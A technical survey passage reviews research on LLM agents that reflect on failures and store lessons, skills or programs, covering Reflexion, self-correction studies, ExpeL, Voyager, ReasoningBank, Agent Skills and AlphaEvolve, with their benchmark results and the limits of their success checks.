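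| HumanEval, 164 Python problems | Tests the model wrote itself | One program written by GPT-4 | 11 points, from 80% to 91% |

ALFWorld reports when a task is complete but gives no reason for a failure. A hand-written rule therefore ended an attempt once the agent had repeated an action with the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The researchers also tried using a language model to decide when to stop. With the rule, the Reflexion agent eventually completed 130 of the 134 tasks, while the baseline agent stopped improving after six or seven attempts. This is good evidence that the reflections helped, because both agents could retry and neither needed an answer key. Some of the benefit came from ordinary note-taking, since objects stay in place between attempts and an agent that remembers which drawers it has searched can search the others.

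HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator had the correct answers, but the agent saw only whether its own answer was right. Even that can reveal the answer when a question has two options, because rejecting one leaves only the other. One example asked whether Pete Doherty or Jonny Craig had been in more bands. The agent answered Doherty, and the evaluator rejected this. On the retry, the agent counted seven bands for each man but concluded that Craig had been in more, and passed.

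On HotPotQA, Reflexion raised GPT-4's accuracy from 39% to 51% when the model had to search Wikipedia itself, and from 68% to 80% when the researchers supplied the relevant text. The gain was larger for an older model, text-davinci-003, which rose from 30% to 55% with searching.

### Tests the model wrote itself

For programming, the model wrote up to six tests from the problem description. If its program passed them all, the agent submitted it. Otherwise the agent reflected and rewrote the program. The benchmark's hidden tests determined the final score. Having the model write its own tests is closer to ordinary use than the HotPotQA setup, because a programmer often has a task description but no finished tests.

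Some programs passed the self-written tests but were wrong. These false positives made up 1.4% of the passing programs on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 got with a single program, and Shinn and colleagues attribute the lower score to the false positives.

That can't be the full explanation, because when a wrong first program passes its tests, the agent submits it, and GPT-4 alone would have submitted the same program. Apart from chance differences between runs, Reflexion can fall below the baseline only by replacing correct programs with wrong ones, and it had many opportunities to do so. Of the MBPP programs that failed the self-written tests, 59% were correct and the tests were wrong, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

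Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured this problem in newer models. They asked four models to write ten tests per problem. Depending on the model and benchmark, only 44% to 59% of the test sets had no wrong expected outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.5% on HumanEval before any repair. Two rounds of repair with detailed feedback from correct tests raised its score to 97.6%, while two rounds with its own tests lowered it to 87.2%.

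Self-written tests did better on harder problems, where a failed test is more likely to mean that the program is wrong. GPT-4o's score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, when its only feedback was whether its program had passed. Chen and colleagues also had models trace the values of variables as a program ran, without an expected output or verdict, which is closer to a process check. Tracing raised GPT-4o's score from 76.5% to 79.1% on a version of MBPP with extra tests, though not every model improved.

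Chen and colleagues add that Reflexion ran the hidden tests on programs before repairing them. If the loop stopped whenever those tests passed, they protected correct programs from bad edits and accounted for part of the 11-point gain. But Reflexion scored below its starting point on MBPP, which should not have happened if correct programs were protected.

A simple safeguard is to undo bad repairs. The method in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) generates several tests, uses one as feedback, and keeps the edited program only if it passes more of them than before. This prevents the model from fixing one test by breaking others, but the tests themselves can be wrong.

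### How much the reflections contributed

Shinn and colleagues tried removing parts of the system on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no reflections, 52% with reflections but no tests, and 68% with both. Each 8-point difference is only four problems. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was already correct and made harmful edits. On HotPotQA, reflections added 8 points, or eight questions, compared with simply showing the agent its last trajectory.

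The HumanEval comparison also lacked an obvious baseline, an agent that retries without reflecting. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested one in *AI Agents That Matter*. If a program failed the example tests in the problem description, their agent tried again at a gradually higher temperature, for up to five attempts. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best specialized agent, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run. They concluded that it was still unclear whether reflection helps with writing code, and that it might help more on harder tasks.

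Later experiments give some support to both sides. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised every tested model's pass rate on open-ended tasks, but 85% of the attempts after a reflection repeated the original type of mistake. A plain instruction to retry did about as well as some of the reflection prompts. But the content of a reflection can matter a great deal. In a test on AIME problems in *SRPO* (2026), the benefit disappeared when the model received reflections in the same format that were written for other problems.

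Reflexion also failed to help in two of the original experiments. A weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On WebShop, where an agent finds and buys products in a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving. The agent's reflections were unhelpful, and the task required more varied searches than it tried.

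None of these experiments tests transfer to new tasks, because the agent always retries the task that produced the reflection. A reflection such as "The lamp is on desk 1" is useful only in that room. The ALFWorld result shows how many of 134 tasks an agent can complete with up to 12 attempts at each, but not whether its reflections would improve its first attempt at a new task.

### Removing the answer key

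On HotPotQA, Reflexion also used the reference answer to decide when the agent should stop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens without it. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program ended the rounds as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

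| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopping when right | No answer key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

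(1 − *p*)·*r* − *p*·*d*

If an answer key stops the process at a right answer, *d* is 0 and accuracy can't fall. Without the key, a good model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first. If its review spoiled 5% of those answers, about ten, accuracy would fall even if it fixed all nine wrong ones.

The answer key can also make guessing look like self-correction. If GPT-3.5 had chosen at random among the remaining options after each rejected answer on CommonsenseQA, its accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to 81.9% after one retry and 87.9% after two, close to the 89.7% it actually reached.

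Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Rewording the review prompt didn't solve the problem for GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2. The HotPotQA figures are the least certain because they come from only 100 questions.

The criticism applies to Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment but not to all of Reflexion. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the HotPotQA test unrealistic because anyone who has the right answer doesn't need the agent. But they count the household and programming experiments as fair uses of external feedback, since a simulation or a code interpreter would be available in practice.

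Their survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks when its only feedback came from prompting itself. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. The survey also found that models can usually improve an answer once they have reliable feedback, so the main difficulty is producing that feedback.

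### Reliable feedback and newer models

*DecompGym* (2026) supports the case for reflection with external feedback. Its agents design algorithms that split large optimization problems into smaller ones, and a judge explains why it rejected an attempt. Of the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with a reflection on the judge's explanation solved 94, compared with 67 for starting afresh. Starting afresh took ten attempts in total to match what reflection achieved in three. But the reflecting agents also received their previous program, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reflection itself.

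Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that a model can receive a correct error report from a tool and still identify the wrong cause, as the bar's agent did.

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023. Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that look for mistakes while they reason, starting with systems such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning. Every model could recover from some of the errors, including models whose developers had not advertised training for this. Only DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had no meaningful drop in accuracy.

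Reviewing a finished answer remained difficult for the reasoning models of 2025. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, with a checklist of what each answer should contain. Over five rounds without feedback, the scores of commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 31.3% and had plenty of room to improve. When the researchers told the models which checklist items they had missed, most large models scored above 90%. Such feedback makes the task easier, since it tells the model what a good answer should include. Claude Sonnet 4 did improve its own answers on AIME problems without guidance, so a model's ability to correct itself also depends on the task.

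Results from 2026 are more favorable to unaided self-correction, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports improvements on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning problems and word games. The gains were most consistent where answers were easy to verify, and stronger models sometimes gained little. The experiments didn't compare revision with using the same effort to generate several independent answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), Phi-4-reasoning's score on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, rose from 74.0% to 78.3% after revision. The researchers don't claim the improvement is statistically established.

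Starting accuracy still matters, as the formula predicts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that on HotPotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right. Some apparent corrections change only the format of an answer, so that a scoring program that missed it in the first response finds it in the revision. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) traced nearly all of the swing between gains and losses from self-correction in small and medium-sized models to this kind of formatting problem.

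## ExpeL, Voyager and their successors, 2023 to 2026: carrying lessons and skills to new tasks

A Reflexion agent writes notes for another try at the same task. ExpeL uses this method on a set of training tasks, then turns the results into advice for new tasks, each of which the agent may attempt only once. Zhao and colleagues compare the agent to a student who works through practice problems before an exam.

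### How ExpeL builds its list of insights

1. The agent attempts each training task and retries up to three times, with a reflection after each failure. The system saves every trajectory, including the failed ones.
2. GPT-4 reads the trajectories in small groups. Some groups pair a failure with a success at the same task. Others contain up to eight successes at different tasks.
3. After each group, GPT-4 edits a list of lessons, which Zhao and colleagues call insights. It can add an insight, reword one, upvote one or downvote one, with at most four operations per group.
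4. On a new task, the agent's prompt contains the whole list, along with the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

One insight from ALFWorld was that an agent searching for an object should consider how people normally use it. An agent without this insight looked for a pan on countertops and in cabinets and drawers, and failed the task. The ExpeL agent started with the stove burners and found the pan on the second one.

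The researchers used half of each benchmark for training and the other half for testing, then swapped the halves. GPT-3.5 carried out the tasks.

| Agent | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No stored experience (ReAct) | 28% | 40% |
| ExpeL, similar trajectories only | 31% | 55% |
| ExpeL, insights only | 36% | 50% |
| ExpeL, both | 39% | 59% |
| Reflexion, after three retries | 40% | 54% |

With one attempt per task, ExpeL did about as well as Reflexion did with four, though it only came close on the shopping tasks in WebShop. General advice helped more than worked examples in answering questions, but the reverse was true in ALFWorld, where the agent has to get the exact commands right.

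ALFWorld success fell from 59% to 42.5% when the researchers retrieved successful trajectories at random instead of by similarity. This was below the 50% that the agent reached with insights alone, so a successful trajectory from an unrelated task can apparently be worse than no retrieved example.

Adding Reflexion's self-criticisms to GPT-4's input also lowered HotPotQA accuracy, from 39% to 29%, almost to the baseline. Zhao and colleagues suspect that invented details in the reflections misled GPT-4.

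### What a vote counts

A new insight starts with a count of 2. If GPT-4 has since upvoted it *u* times, edited it *e* times and downvoted it *d* times, its count is

*c* = 2 + *u* + *e* − *d*

and the system deletes it when *c* reaches 0. The instructions tell GPT-4 to upvote an insight that is "strongly relevant for the task" and to downvote one that contradicts or duplicates another. A true insight can therefore lose points for being redundant. An edit adds a point and keeps the earlier ones, even though those votes were for a different wording.

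In these votes, GPT-4 can only judge whether an insight seems to fit attempts the agent made without it, because the agent gathered all its trajectories before the list of insights existed. The votes therefore can't reflect what happens when an agent follows an insight.

The votes also aren't independent, because the same model casts all of them. If GPT-4 made the same mistake as the bar's agent, it could find support for "upgrade the library" in ten similar repairs and upvote it each time, and the high count would show only that it had repeated the same interpretation.

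The held-out tasks test the list as a whole, and the rise from 28% to 39% is good evidence that the insights and examples together help. But a false or useless insight can stay on the list if the others are good enough.

An insight can also be useful only because of how a benchmark scores answers. One HotPotQA insight was that, after several failed searches, the answer might be in what the agent had already read. In one task, the agent had to name the team that a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939. It had read about an Oklahoma player from that year, assumed he was the right man, and correctly answered "Oklahoma Sooners". The agent without insights replied that no information was available and got no credit. HotPotQA doesn't penalize a wrong guess more than a non-answer, so encouraging guesses raises the score. The same advice could be harmful where a wrong answer is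 worse than none, but the insight doesn't include that condition.

*Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (Ye and Yu, 2026) keeps ExpeL's editing operations, adds one for merging similar rules, and trains the agent's weights at the same time. The agent gathers new trajectories with the highest-rated rules in its prompt, so the model that votes on rules can at least read attempts made with them, though the vote is still that model's opinion. Ye and Yu also warn that a once-useful rule can become misleading as training changes the agent.

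### From one question-answering task to another

Zhao and colleagues tested whether insights from HotPotQA would help on FEVER, where the agent searches Wikipedia to decide whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle. GPT-4 first condensed the insights into a paragraph of advice, using a few FEVER examples as a guide. With this advice, the agent judged 70% of claims correctly, compared with 63% for the ReAct agent. When GPT-4 wrote the advice without seeing FEVER examples, the score was 65%, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the smaller gain may be due to chance.

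The two tasks are similar in that they use the same search tool, and much of the advice concerns searching, such as rewording a query that found nothing. The experiment also did not test an agent using advice that GPT-4 had written from the FEVER examples alone, so some of the seven points may come from GPT-4's general knowledge of how to check a claim rather than from experience on HotPotQA.

### Voyager stores programs

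The agent in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stores programs instead of advice. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and use them to make better and better tools.

GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory and surroundings, then writes a program for it. The game runs the program and returns any errors and other feedback, such as that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. GPT-4 uses this feedback to revise the code. In one case it tried to make an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and changed it to a wooden axe after the error message.

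GPT-4, prompted separately with the task and the agent's current state, judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the system stores the program under a short description. If the agent has not completed the task after four rounds, it moves on to another. For later tasks, the system retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and new programs can call old ones.

The model that judges whether a task is complete can often rely on simple facts, such as whether there is now a shovel in the inventory. It sometimes failed to recognize spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Even so, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item when the researchers removed this check.

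To test transfer, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. With its skill library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but averaged 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT, another agent, went from no successes to 4 out of 12 when given Voyager's library, so the programs were of some use to an agent that hadn't written them.

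A stored program has an advantage over a written lesson because an agent can run it again. If something is missing, the program may stop with an error that the agent can read and correct, whereas a false sentence in a prompt produces no error message. An agent can also combine programs into longer ones, as Voyager did with its simpler Minecraft skills.

A successful run shows only that the program worked in one place, with whatever the agent had at the time. One program in the Voyager paper, craftStoneShovelWithTable, makes a stone shovel and looks for acacia wood if the agent is short of planks. Other kinds of wood would also work, and the program would probably fail in a forest without acacia trees, but its name doesn't mention acacia. Voyager asks GPT-4 to write general, reusable code, but it doesn't test a program under varied conditions before storing it or record where it should work.

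### Workflows and cheatsheets

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that store workflows, which are something between written lessons and programs. A workflow consists of a goal and a series of steps, each with a description of the web page, the agent's reasoning and an action. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so a search for dry cat food becomes a search for any product. Workflows can build on each other, as when an agent that had stored how to find a place by name later stored a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code.

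When there are no human-made examples to learn from, the system makes workflows only from attempts that a language model has checked and accepted. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites, a GPT-4 agent with workflows solved 35.5%, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written knowledge of the sites.

Many WebArena tasks are variations on one template, so a workflow could succeed just by repeating a known solution with a different product or place. A second test therefore used only one task from each template. The agent solved 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 20.5% for a similar agent without workflows. This is better evidence of transfer than the main result, although the tasks still used the same websites.

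In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a model keeps a single document of strategies and pieces of code. After each answer, it judges without an answer key whether the solution was correct and useful, then revises the document.

This worked extremely well on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the cheatsheet instructions but an empty memory, and 99% with the memory. Early in the test, it wrote a program that tries the possible combinations, then used it for the remaining puzzles. The comparison with the empty memory is strong evidence that the stored material caused most of the improvement. But all the puzzles have the same form, so the program wasn't tested on a different kind of problem.

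Other models gained much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and went from 12% to 14%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained little across the tasks. Suzgun and colleagues found that it produced too few correct solutions and filled its memory with flawed strategies. Having a model check its own answers is therefore least reliable for weaker models.

### ReasoningBank: the agent's model judges its own success

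Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, measured how often such a judge is wrong. Their agent receives tasks one at a time and never learns the official result. After each attempt, the system does the following:

1. The model that carried out the task reads the request, the trajectory, the final web page and its own reply, then labels the attempt a success or a failure.
2. After a success, a prompt asks the model why the attempt worked and what strategy it can reuse. After a failure, a prompt asks what went wrong and how to prevent it.
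3. The model writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
4. The system adds the items to the store without testing or removing any.

On a new task, the system retrieves the items from the most similar past task and prompts the agent to discuss at every step whether to use each one.

The system stores items from both successes and failures, so the judge's verdict determines only whether the model writes a strategy or a warning. If the judge mistakes a failure for a success, the model has to explain why a failed method worked.

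On WebArena's shopping tasks, the judge agreed with the official result 72.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on successes and failures, a smaller share of the attempts it labels as successes will be real when the tasks are harder. When 50 of 100 attempts succeed, it labels about 36 of them and 14 of the failures as successes, so about 73% of those labels are correct. When only 10 succeed, it labels about 7 of them and 25 of the failures as successes, so fewer than a quarter of those labels are correct.

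Ouyang and colleagues then replaced the judge with the official labels and flipped some at random. The agent's success rate hardly changed as label accuracy varied between 70% and 90%, although perfect labels gave the best result. They conclude that the method tolerates errors by the judge. The labels may also matter little, because the model reads the same trajectory either way and can often find something sensible to write. Random flips are also probably less harmful than a real judge's mistakes, because a judge that always accepts the same kind of plausible failure could lead the model to store the same bad advice repeatedly.

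The overall results don't depend on the judge, because the researchers scored the tasks with the official checks.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

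SWE-Bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs, and an agent solves one if its repair passes the tests. The gains across two different kinds of work suggest that the stored advice is useful on average, even with many wrong labels. Advice from failed attempts contributed to the gains. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.5% with advice from successes only and 49.7% with advice from both successes and failures.

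The evidence for transfer across websites is weaker. Only 29 of the WebArena tasks involve more than one site, and ReasoningBank solved one or two more of them than the agent without memory, depending on the model. On Mind2Web, a larger set of recorded web tasks, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct steps in unfamiliar domains from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

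In a version that uses more compute, the agent attempts each task five times, and the model compares the attempts before writing anything. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's WebArena score from 48.8% to 51.8%. Comparing a success with a failure at the same task gives better evidence of what made the difference than a single trajectory does, although the attempts may differ in several ways at once.

### ACE and Agent Skills

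*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, which builds up advice for the agent's prompt. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes ACE's routine as generation, reflection and curation, in which a model attempts tasks, examines the attempts and edits the advice. The model checks new advice during curation, but repeated editing can degrade existing advice. ACE's routine is fixed, while the 2026 paper's method lets an agent change the routine as well as the advice. This method reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

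Anthropic's Agent Skills, released in 2025, is a file format rather than a learning method. A skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also include programs and reference material. The agent sees the names and descriptions first and opens the full instructions when a skill seems relevant. The description can include when to use the skill, which was often unclear from Voyager's program names. But the format doesn't require anyone to test whether the description is accurate or the instructions work.

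A developer can add such a test. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recuris, which stores skills in this format. When the agent fails, a second agent looks for the cause and proposes a change to the skills or to the rules for using them. Recuris accepts the change only if it fixes the failed tasks without lowering performance on a separate set. On the retail part of τ²-Bench, a test of conversations that require tools, Recuris raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%. Recuris also tracks which goals are unfinished, so the skills account for only part of these gains.

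Yu and colleagues also tested how often the second agent could correctly identify the faulty part of the system. It did so in 64.8% of cases when it was given a detailed record of goals, skills, actions and results, but in 13.0% when it was given only the outcome. A failed outcome check alone is therefore a poor guide to which stored item needs changing.

### Reusing successful attempts without writing lessons

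The strongest case for simple outcome filtering comes from a system that writes no lessons. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) gave a GPT-4o-mini agent 18 human-written examples of ALFWorld tasks and had it attempt 3,500 training tasks. The system stored every successful trajectory, discarded the failures, and retrieved the six most relevant examples at each step of a new task. Success on test tasks rose from 73% to 89%, slightly above the 88% that the larger GPT-4o reached with only the human-written examples.

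The researchers then selected trajectories by how useful they had been later. If *τ* is a stored trajectory, *f*ᵢ(*τ*) is the number of times the agent retrieved it during task *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed, then its score is

*Q*(*τ*) = Σᵢ *o*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ(*τ*) / Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*τ*)

A trajectory retrieved three times during a successful task and once during a failed one scores 0.75. For each training task, the system kept only the successful trajectory with the highest score. It also grew five stores in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. Together, these steps raised ALFWorld success to 93%. Without stored successes, the agent needed three attempts per task to reach 92%.

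Saving every successful attempt accounted for 16 of the 20 points of improvement. ALFWorld suits this approach because the simulation reliably reports success and many of the tasks are alike. The method also avoids a major source of error in ExpeL and ReasoningBank, because no model has to explain why an attempt worked. The agent can copy its earlier actions, including any unnecessary steps.

Even so, some successes were better examples than others. When Sarukkai and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring successful trajectory for each task, the agent did worse on ALFWorld and on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements. They explain that some attempts succeed despite bad decisions, which cause failures when the agent repeats them.

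Unlike ExpeL's votes, the score *Q* is a check at reuse, because it depends on what happened after the agent retrieved the trajectory. But it only measures a correlation. A trajectory retrieved mostly on easy tasks will score well even if it contributes nothing, and all the examples in the prompt share the credit for a success. The score also needs plenty of data. With only 100 training tasks, the full selection procedure reached 81%, below the 84% from keeping every successful trajectory.

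### When a stored skill doesn't fit the task

Choosing the right skill becomes harder as a task gets longer. Yu and colleagues report that agents lose track of unfinished goals and call skills that no longer suit the situation. Recuris addresses this by choosing skills based on the task's current state. One version intercepts actions that would change something, such as a customer's order, and supplies the relevant skill before the agent can proceed. The whole system helped most on the longest tasks, with a gain of 32.2 points, which is consistent with poor skill selection being a large part of the problem.

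Unsuitable skills can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no stored skills. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues on 912 Mind2Web tasks in unfamiliar domains, Agent Workflow Memory lowered the share of correct steps from 31.9% to 30.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 35.0% to 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drops are small, and Wang, Mao and colleagues had found gains on such tasks in 2024, so the effect probably depends on the model and the setup. Similarity search offers limited protection because outdated knowledge can still appear highly relevant, as Luo and colleagues note.

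The table compares what each system checks before it stores an item and when an agent uses the item again.

| System | Unit stored | Admission check | Check at reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Insights and successful trajectories | GPT-4's edits and votes for insights; a successful outcome for trajectories | None |
| Voyager | Programs with descriptions | The program runs, and GPT-4 judges the task complete | The program runs again and can return errors |
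| Agent Workflow Memory | Steps with placeholders | A model judges the attempt successful | None for the old workflow |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies and code | The model judges its own answer | The model may revise or delete entries |
| ReasoningBank | Strategies and warnings | None; the model's verdict affects only how it writes the item | The agent considers whether the item applies |
| ACE | Advice for the prompt | A model curates the advice | Later rounds of curation |
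| Agent Skills | Folders of instructions and optional code | None required | The agent compares the description with the task |
| Recuris | Skills in the Agent Skills format | The change repairs failures without lowering results on separate tasks | Programs compare claimed progress with tool results |
| Self-generated examples | Successful trajectories | The environment reports success | Success rate after retrieval, during training only |

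## AlphaEvolve, 2025: keeping the programs that score well

AlphaEvolve scores its stored programs with ordinary code that the user writes for the problem, whereas Voyager uses a language model to judge whether a task is complete. For some problems, the user's code can define success exactly.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The method comes from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system published in *Nature* in January 2024. Many mathematical problems involve finding the largest or smallest object that obeys some rule. For example, one problem is to find a network of 50 points with as many connecting lines as possible but no loop of three or four lines. A standard computer search starts with a random network, changes one line at a time and keeps the changes that raise the score. It often gets stuck at a mediocre network that no single change improves.

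FunSearch searches among Python programs that build such objects. A language model writes variations on an existing program, and the system runs each one and scores the object it builds. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs helps because many of the best objects have short descriptions as code, while many of the mediocre ones where a search gets stuck may not. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three forming a line.

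FunSearch changes a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needs millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can change a whole file of several hundred lines, in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from larger models. Its evaluations can take hours and can produce several scores at once. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from its database, usually a program with a high score.
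2. It builds a prompt from the parent, other earlier programs, the user's description of the problem and any advice from the user.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent's code, which produce a new program, the child.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. The system stores the child with its score, so that it can become a parent in turn.

If the system always chose the highest-scoring parent, the database would soon fill with variations on one early success. AlphaEvolve preserves variety in two ways, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026). It divides the programs among several "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. It also uses MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into cells by features other than their score and keeps the best program in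 each cell, so an unusual program can stay in the database even when a more conventional one scores higher. In OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, these features are a program's length and how much its code differs from that of other programs.

Mixing models can also help. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only a powerful model sometimes did worse than runs that also used a cheaper one, whose ideas were generally worse but added variety.

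In the best-known result from Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best, based on a method from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also looked for a way to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It reached 2.635, compared with 2.634 for the best packing by people.

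Georgiev and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. They found it good at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had found time to try, but poorly suited to problems that need a deep new idea.

### When the score defines success

A packing consists of a center (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a radius *r*ᵢ for each circle. The evaluator has to check that every circle lies inside the square and that no two circles overlap:

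*r*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ for every circle

distance between centers *i* and *j* ≥ *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ for every pair

If these conditions hold, the score is the sum of the radii. The only errors left are rounding errors, which a mathematician can remove by shrinking the circles slightly. This is the best case for an outcome check. Unlike the test in the bar example, this evaluator examines the item the user wants to keep, so the packing is valid even if the program that found it was badly written.

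Georgiev and colleagues use this heavily in what they call search mode. Each program in the database searches for an object instead of constructing one directly. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a fast search through millions of candidates. A new program starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Broad searches tend to score well early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments do better later.

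A chain of programs that nobody fully understands may therefore have produced the final object, but anyone can check the object. The evaluator provides weaker evidence about the programs. A program that made the last small improvement to a nearly finished packing might do badly from a random start, or with 27 circles. This doesn't matter to a user who wants only the packing.

### When a program must work for every *n*

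In generalizer mode, the program itself is the result. It must build a good object for any size *n*, but the evaluator can try only some sizes, so a high score shows only that the program works for the ones tested.

The finite-field Kakeya problem shows how researchers can close this gap. It uses the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is prime, with arithmetic that returns to 0 after *p* − 1. In three dimensions, each point is given by three of these numbers, so the space has *p*³ points. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest one.

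AlphaEvolve wrote programs that take *p* and build a Kakeya set. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, adjusted for the size of the space. One program's sets in three dimensions had at most

*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The improvement was slight, since the best earlier construction had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder.

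The tests alone could not establish this for every such prime. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size of the sets and a proof that it was correct. They compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. A match made a mistake in the proof less likely but did not rule one out. AlphaProof, another Google system, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof covers all such primes, including those the evaluator never tried.

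In 2025 the last step worked only for fairly simple proofs that used material already in Lean's mathematical library. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. Deep Think's formula was also approximate, with an error that grows like *p*^(3/2), so there were no exact sizes to compare it with. The mathematicians checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

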